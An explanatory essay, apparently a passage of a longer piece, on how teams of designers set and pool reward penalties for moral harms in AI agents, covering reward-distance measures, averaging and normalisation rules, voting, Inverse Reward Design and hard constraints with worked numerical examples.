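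A safe test environment can also hide a disagreement. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions for a small grid, Path and Cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, the same route is best under both. If it sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling and losing 4. Designers who test their agents only where actions never go wrong could conclude that their penalties for accidents are interchangeable.

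Skalse and colleagues object that the EPIC limit compares regret with the overall size of the rewards, including rewards for events that may be impossible in the environment. Their distance, STARC, limits regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst returns the agent could achieve. They also prove a lower limit, so a large STARC distance guarantees that some change of policy is acceptable under one reward function but loses a lot of reward under the other.

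This is a better guarantee, but it can still allow a lot of harm. In A's one-step choice, returns run from −1,000 to 10, a range of 1,010 points, so a regret of 1% of the range is about 10 points. Under A's numbers, a 1% chance of killing someone lowers the expected return by about the same amount. Even a guarantee that limits regret to 1% of the range could therefore allow roughly one extra death in every hundred runs.

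### Similar numbers and different behaviour

Researchers who test reward-learning methods often check how close the learned weights are to the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure*, review these checks and find them unreliable. A popular check is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that if alignment is even slightly below 1, there is no limit to how much reward the agent might lose.

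A's and B's numbers, including the 10 points for the task, have an alignment of 0.99999, but their agents make opposite choices when earning those points carries a 0.5% to 1% risk of killing someone. For A and C, the alignment is 0.92, and the agents make opposite choices when the risk is between 1% and 33%.

One reason for the poor match is that behaviour often changes in jumps. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe a robot that has to get past an obstacle. It takes the same tight path round one side over a range of weights, until a slightly higher weight on short routes sends it round the other side. A designer who tries a few penalties within that range will see no change and may wrongly conclude that the number doesn't matter.

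The same error in the weights can also have different effects in different places. In one of their examples, a user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, and two estimates of those weights are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. On one route, the first estimate loses 0.08 points and the second loses 0.52. On another, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing.

In simulations of three robot tasks, the correlation between alignment and the reward earned averaged only .41 to .45. Checking the reward directly in one setting wasn't a dependable substitute, because the average correlation between rewards in different settings was .44 for a mobile robot, .48 for a driving task and .80 for a robot serving drinks. The tasks were fairly simple and the weights were random instead of learned, so these figures may not apply to a carefully trained agent.

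Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing test cases deliberately to find the worst failures. For moral penalties, testers can use the designers' own numbers to choose those cases. A few hundred ordinary tasks might never distinguish A, B and C, but two jobs worth 10 points each, one with a 0.7% risk of killing someone and one with a 10% risk, would distinguish all three.

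## Building one reward from several designers' numbers

An agent needs a single reward function, so a team whose members have set different penalties has to combine them somehow. Three common averages give these results for designers A, B and C:

| Outcome | A | B | C | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Destroying property | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 |
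| Injuring someone | 50 | 100 | 10 | 53 | 37 | 50 |
| Killing someone | 1,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 1,010 | 391 | 1,000 |
| Highest risk of killing accepted for 10 points | 1% | 0.5% | 33% | 1% | 2.6% | 1% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, which amounts to averaging their logarithms.

For killing, the arithmetic mean and the median are close only by coincidence. If B had written 20,000 instead of 2,000, the arithmetic mean would rise to 7,010 and the geometric mean to 843, while the median would stay at 1,000. If C had written 3 instead of 30, the arithmetic mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall to 182. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest number. The geometric mean rises or falls by the same factor whichever designer's number is multiplied or divided by ten, and a single zero makes it zero.

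When an agent must decide whether to risk one kind of harm for a fixed gain, using the median of the designers' penalties leads it to the choice that most of them would reach with their own numbers. This can fail when a decision involves several harms, because the median penalty for each harm can come from a different person, as could happen with GiveWell's staff weights.

The arithmetic mean of the designers' exchange rates also depends on whether the rates are written as lies per death or deaths per lie. A and B treat a death as being as bad as 1,000 lies, and C treats it as being as bad as 30, so the mean is 677 lies per death. If the team instead averages the fraction of a death that equals one lie (0.001, 0.001 and 0.033), the result is equivalent to only 85 lies per death. The geometric mean is 311 lies per death and the median is 1,000, whichever way the rates are written.

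### Putting the numbers on one scale

Suppose C had multiplied everything by 100, with 1,000 points for the task, 100 off for a lie and 3,000 off for a killing. This wouldn't change the best policies for C's agent. But the arithmetic means would now be 340 for the task and 2,000 for killing, so the pooled agent would accept a 17% risk of killing someone to finish a task, up from 1%. The medians would become B's numbers, and only the geometric means would keep the same ratios.

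A team can prevent this by fixing the task reward at 10 for everyone, as A, B and C did. It still has to check that everyone set their penalties relative to that 10. If B's penalties are doubled only because B used a different scale, the team should halve them before pooling, which lowers the arithmetic mean for killing to 677 and the geometric mean to 311. If B actually thinks each wrong outweighs twice as many finished tasks, halving the penalties would discard that opinion.

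### How many designers it takes

The usual argument for averaging is that errors cancel out. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of designers needed for a pooled reliability of R_k when one designer's reliability is R:

k = R_k(1 − R) / [R(1 − R_k)]

For a pooled reliability of 0.8, this is 4(1 − R)/R.

| Reliability of one designer | Designers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 10 |
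| 0.5 | 4 |

By the same formula, it would take about 63 mock jurors naming dollar amounts to reach 0.8, but only six giving punishment ratings.

Averaging designers' numbers works if they share the same underlying judgement and differ only by independent errors, because the errors cancel and the average approaches that judgement. If designers hold different values, a larger panel only gives a more precise average of those values. For example, Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) uses data on life satisfaction to value averting a young child's death under two philosophical accounts of why death is bad. One account counts all the satisfaction the child would have had, and values averting the death at 154 doublings of a person's consumption for a year. The other discounts this loss because a small child has only a weak psychological connection to their future self, which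 lowers the figure to 33. The geometric mean is 71, which neither account supports. The two accounts also imply different choices between saving a two-year-old and saving a 20-year-old.

Pooling can also produce behaviour that most of the team opposes. An agent whose penalty is the geometric mean would accept a 2% risk of killing someone to gain 10 points. The expected result of accepting is −10 under A's numbers and −30 under B's, and it is positive only under C's.

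One check, from *Dispersion of group judgments*, is to calculate how many times larger or smaller than the geometric mean a typical answer is. For A, B and C, this factor is about 1.4 for lying and 5.5 for killing. If the spread is too wide for one number to represent the group, the method divides the group into subgroups. A wide spread could still be error, so the team also needs to ask everyone again. If designers differ only through occasion error, asking one person ten times, with gaps long enough to forget earlier answers, should work about as well as asking ten people once. If they differ in values, asking one person repeatedly will only give a very accurate picture of that person's view.

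### Weighted sums and the problem of units

The economist John Harsanyi looked for conditions that any reasonable way of combining people's evaluations should meet. His 1955 theorem assumes that each person's evaluation of gambles and the overall evaluation all follow expected utility theory, and that if two gambles are equally good for everybody, they are equally good overall. It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of the individual values.

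Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with fruit. Ann and Bob both like coconuts least, which gets a value of 0, and bananas most, which gets 1. Ann values an apple at a, and Bob values a strawberry at s. Now compare two coin-flips:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails gives them both coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

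Each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they want in either coin-flip, so the two coin-flips must be equally good overall. Two coconuts count as zero, so the value of giving both people the fruit they want must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob. This sum is w·a + v·s, where w is the overall value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v is the value of the reverse.

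The theorem doesn't supply w and v. Each person's unit is arbitrary, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody chooses the units. Equal weights on the designers' tables as written give the arithmetic mean, in which B's penalty for killing counts 67 times as much as C's. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) describes this as one of the economist Amartya Sen's main objections. Sen argued that nobody can determine the weights independently of the utilities they multiply. Kenneth Arrow went further, holding that comparing different people's utilities has no meaning. Sen replied that a planner ranking social options may need such comparisons anyway, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains.

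The theorem is also about what is good for people, while a penalty is a designer's opinion about what is good. Applying the theorem to designers seems reasonable if they agree on the facts. If they disagree about probabilities, a combined view can't always be both coherent and consistent with the preferences they all share. A team should therefore agree on how likely an action is to injure someone before it combines its members' views on how bad the injury would be.

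### Giving every designer an equal say

Philosophers face a similar problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is right, because the theories don't share a unit. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively recommends dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation across the available options. This is meant to give equal influence to theories the person finds equally credible.

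The article rejects the simpler rule of giving every theory the same range from best to worst. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one, so Sophie would have to tell the truth even though she is only 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong.

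In the running example, variance normalisation produces pooled penalties much closer to C's numbers than to A's or B's. Weighting the five outcomes in the designers' tables equally, normalising each designer's numbers, adding them and rescaling the task reward to 10 gives penalties of about 1 for lying, 3 for property damage, 13 for an injury and 92 for a killing. Nearly all the spread in A's and B's numbers comes from killing, so after normalisation these two designers have little influence over the other outcomes or the task.

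The result depends heavily on the list of outcomes. If the team leaves killing out when it calculates the standard deviations, the penalty for killing rises from 92 to 455. The article proposes averaging over all the choices a person might face, weighted by how likely each one seemed before any evidence came in, but describes this as hard to apply. Normalising separately for each decision is easier, but can lead to cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

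Another objection to normalisation is that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, so a theory with low stakes should have less influence. This objection is weaker for designers, because they are people. But normalisation would also remove B's doubling, even if B meant it.

### Voting on actions

Designers could vote on what the agent does instead of averaging their numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested two voting systems for combining moral theories. They used small simulated versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people onto one.

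In Nash voting, each theory has a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions during an episode. In the simplest dilemma, whichever theory had the higher credence won, no matter how many people were on the track. Simple majority voting among designers has the same flaw. A panel of two people with C's numbers and one with A's would accept a 20% risk of killing someone for 10 points, although A's expected loss is far larger than the two Cs' expected gains.

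Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise in another dilemma, where the agent could push one man in front of the trolley, divert it onto two people or do nothing. Pushing ranked first under utilitarianism, and doing nothing ranked first under a theory that counts only harms the agent causes. Diverting the trolley ranked second under both theories when many people were at risk, but the agent almost never did this under Nash voting.

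Variance voting, which normalises each theory's values before adding them, produced the compromise when the two theories had similar credence. It failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people and is never the best choice under either theory. Adding this action often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday had a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the other theory, so normalisation shrank utilitarianism's other preferences more. Leaving killing out of the designers' list changed their pooled penalties for much the same reason.

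Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Ecoffet and Lehman cite Arrow's theorem, under which no voting system without randomness or a dictator can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options. Once the variances stop changing, though, variance voting reduces to a weighted sum, so a team could write the result as one reward function.

### GiveWell's blend

GiveWell pooled three sources to set its 2020 weights for deaths at different ages. It gave 60% to a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 30% to years of life lost, a standard measure of how much longer the person could have expected to live, and 10% to the 2018 weights of one employee, who represented the staff because his weights were near the median. Years of life lost partly represented the people IDinsight had surveyed in Kenya and Ghana. Their answers were broadly similar but too erratic to use directly, with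 a much higher value for children of 7 and 8 than for those of 6 and 9.

The blend determined only how deaths at different ages compare. GiveWell then scaled the results so that its two weights for malaria deaths, below and above age 5, still averaged 100 doublings of consumption. According to Happier Lives Institute, the figure of 100 came from a staff figure of 47 and a survey figure of 230. The geometric mean of those two is 104 and the arithmetic mean is 139, so using the arithmetic mean could have raised the value of a life by a third.

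GiveWell gave donors the most weight mainly because it found their answers the most plausible. This is sensible, but it means GiveWell's own moral judgement determined whose answers counted most. The donors were mostly men, and they were the only source for the weight on stillbirths. The new weights had a modest practical effect, making three of GiveWell's top charities look 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to cash transfers.

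The research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that taking the median gives very little influence to people who place an enormous value on life, while other rules could give them much more. In its Moral Parliament Tool, imaginary delegates with different moral weights divide a budget. One rule lets the delegates for each view spend a share as they like. This is an attractive way to handle disagreement about charity, but an agent that must either lie or tell the truth can't divide the decision.

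### Treating the numbers as evidence

All of these methods take a designer's numbers at face value. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat them as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers choose numbers that work in the situations they have in mind, so the numbers are weak evidence about other situations. The method has five steps:

1. Record the reward function the designer wrote and the environment they wrote it for.
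2. Work out how an agent following that reward would behave there.
3. List rewards the designer might have intended, and score this behaviour under each.
4. Give more probability to the candidates under which the behaviour scores well, compared with what other written rewards would have achieved.
5. In a new environment, draw a sample of probable candidates and choose the plan with the best worst-case score.

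The fourth step uses Bayes' rule with this model of the designer:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × S)

S is the average score from the third step, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing rewards.

In the main test, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt to grass, but forgets about lava. A robot that follows this reward literally may drive straight through lava on a new map. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original map, so the method allows for the possibility of a severe penalty and steers the robot around lava. The robot entered lava less often with this method, even without a lava detector, although the method worked less well when the robot relied on a classifier that could recognise only the other kinds of terrain.

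Suppose C tested the penalties only on office tasks in which nobody could die. A penalty of 1,000 for killing would have led to the same behaviour as C's 30, so we can infer little about C's values from the 30. If 30 and 1,000 are equally likely to be what C intended, a job that earns 10 points with a 1.5% risk of killing someone is worth either 9.55 points or −5. The average is positive, so an agent that maximised expected reward would accept. A cautious agent would compare the worst case, −5, with the 0 for doing nothing, and refuse.

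This kind of caution requires a reference point. Adding 20 to the value of every option under the 1,000-point candidate, including doing nothing, changes no preference under that candidate. But the worst case for accepting becomes 9.55 while the worst case for doing nothing stays at 0, so the cautious agent accepts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compare every candidate with a common baseline, such as the starting position or typical behaviour in the original environment.

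They acknowledge that a cautious agent avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and that their model assumes designers make simple random mistakes. That is doubtful, since most of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same mistake of scoring how good each state was. The method also can't recover the intended reward unless something close to it is among the candidates.

The method is harder to justify for a group, because it is designed to find one intended reward, and A and C may not share one. A team could instead use the designers' tables as the candidates and have the agent choose the action whose lowest score across the tables is highest. For killing, this would give B a veto, and the agent would refuse to take more than a 0.5% risk of killing to gain 10 points.

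### Designing for one environment at a time

The same idea can make an individual designer's job easier. In Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan's *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a person writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program looks for an intended reward that would explain all of them:

P(intended | all written) ∝ P(intended) × P(written₁ | intended) × … × P(writtenₙ | intended)

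Thirty people tried this on five grid maps, and 60 tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person, a vase and a table. They also did each task the usual way, by finding one set of numbers that worked in every environment. Working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average and reduced regret in new environments by 69.8%.

In further tests with a wider range of maps, the gains were smaller, with time reduced by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. It had little advantage when every map contained all five, because people had to consider every trade-off at once anyway.

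A designer could similarly weigh lies against property damage in an office, and property damage against injuries on a building site. The study is only indirect evidence that this would work, because participants were shown the path they had to produce and only had to find numbers for it. A designer of moral penalties must first decide what the agent should do.

### Constraints and strict priority

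Some designers would rather forbid grave wrongs than assign them numbers. According to IDinsight, many people in the 2025 pilots in Kenya and India who put saving lives ahead of even large amounts of cash gave moral principles as their reason. A designer can express such a view as a hard constraint, which rules out certain actions no matter how much reward they would earn.

"Never kill" is clear when outcomes are certain, but a delivery robot that crosses a road always has some chance of killing someone. Banning all risk would stop the robot from moving, so the designer has to set a maximum acceptable probability, such as 1%. Unlike a penalty, this limit stays the same however much the agent could earn. A's penalty of 1,000 allows a 1% risk for 10 points and a 10% risk for 100.

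Designers can disagree about the limit on the chance of a death as much as about a penalty, and they also have to decide how many jobs the limit covers. A limit of 1% per job allows about ten deaths in 1,000 jobs, but a limit of 1% across all 1,000 jobs allows only about a 0.001% chance per job. Two designers who both write "1%" could therefore mean limits that differ a thousandfold.

Strict priority has a similar problem. In Shakerinava and colleagues' two-number scheme, the ordinary reward matters only when two options are equally safe. Exact ties are rare under risk, so the agent would give up any amount of reward to lower the chance of a death from two in a billion to one in a billion. The designer could count differences below one in a million as ties, but that adds another probability threshold and can create a cycle. An agent might prefer a well-paid job with a risk of 0.8 in a million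 to a safe job, and prefer a better-paid job with a risk of 1.6 in a million to the well-paid one. It would still prefer the safe job to the better-paid one, because those two risks differ by more than one in a million.

Constraints work better for wrongs that an agent can be sure of avoiding, such as saying something it believes to be false. Even then, two constraints may conflict, and the designer must decide which one the agent should break.

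### What designers should report

No pooling rule is neutral, so a team should publish enough for others to combine its numbers differently:

- Each designer's numbers from before any discussion, along with the task reward, any step penalty, and whether the designer was judging how bad an outcome is or what would deter the agent.
- The spread of the penalties and of the exchange rates between outcomes, with the pooled result under at least two rules.
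- Each designer's answers from a second session a few weeks later, without sight of the first, including indifference probabilities at several levels of risk.
- The behaviour of an agent trained on each designer's numbers and on the pooled ones, using the same test cases, and how much each designer's numbers say was lost when the pooled agent chose differently.

The team should settle any disagreement that persists in the second session before it chooses an average.

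The test cases should include some near the pooled agent's limits, such as the job with a 2% risk of killing someone, which the agent accepts under the geometric mean but both A and B reject.
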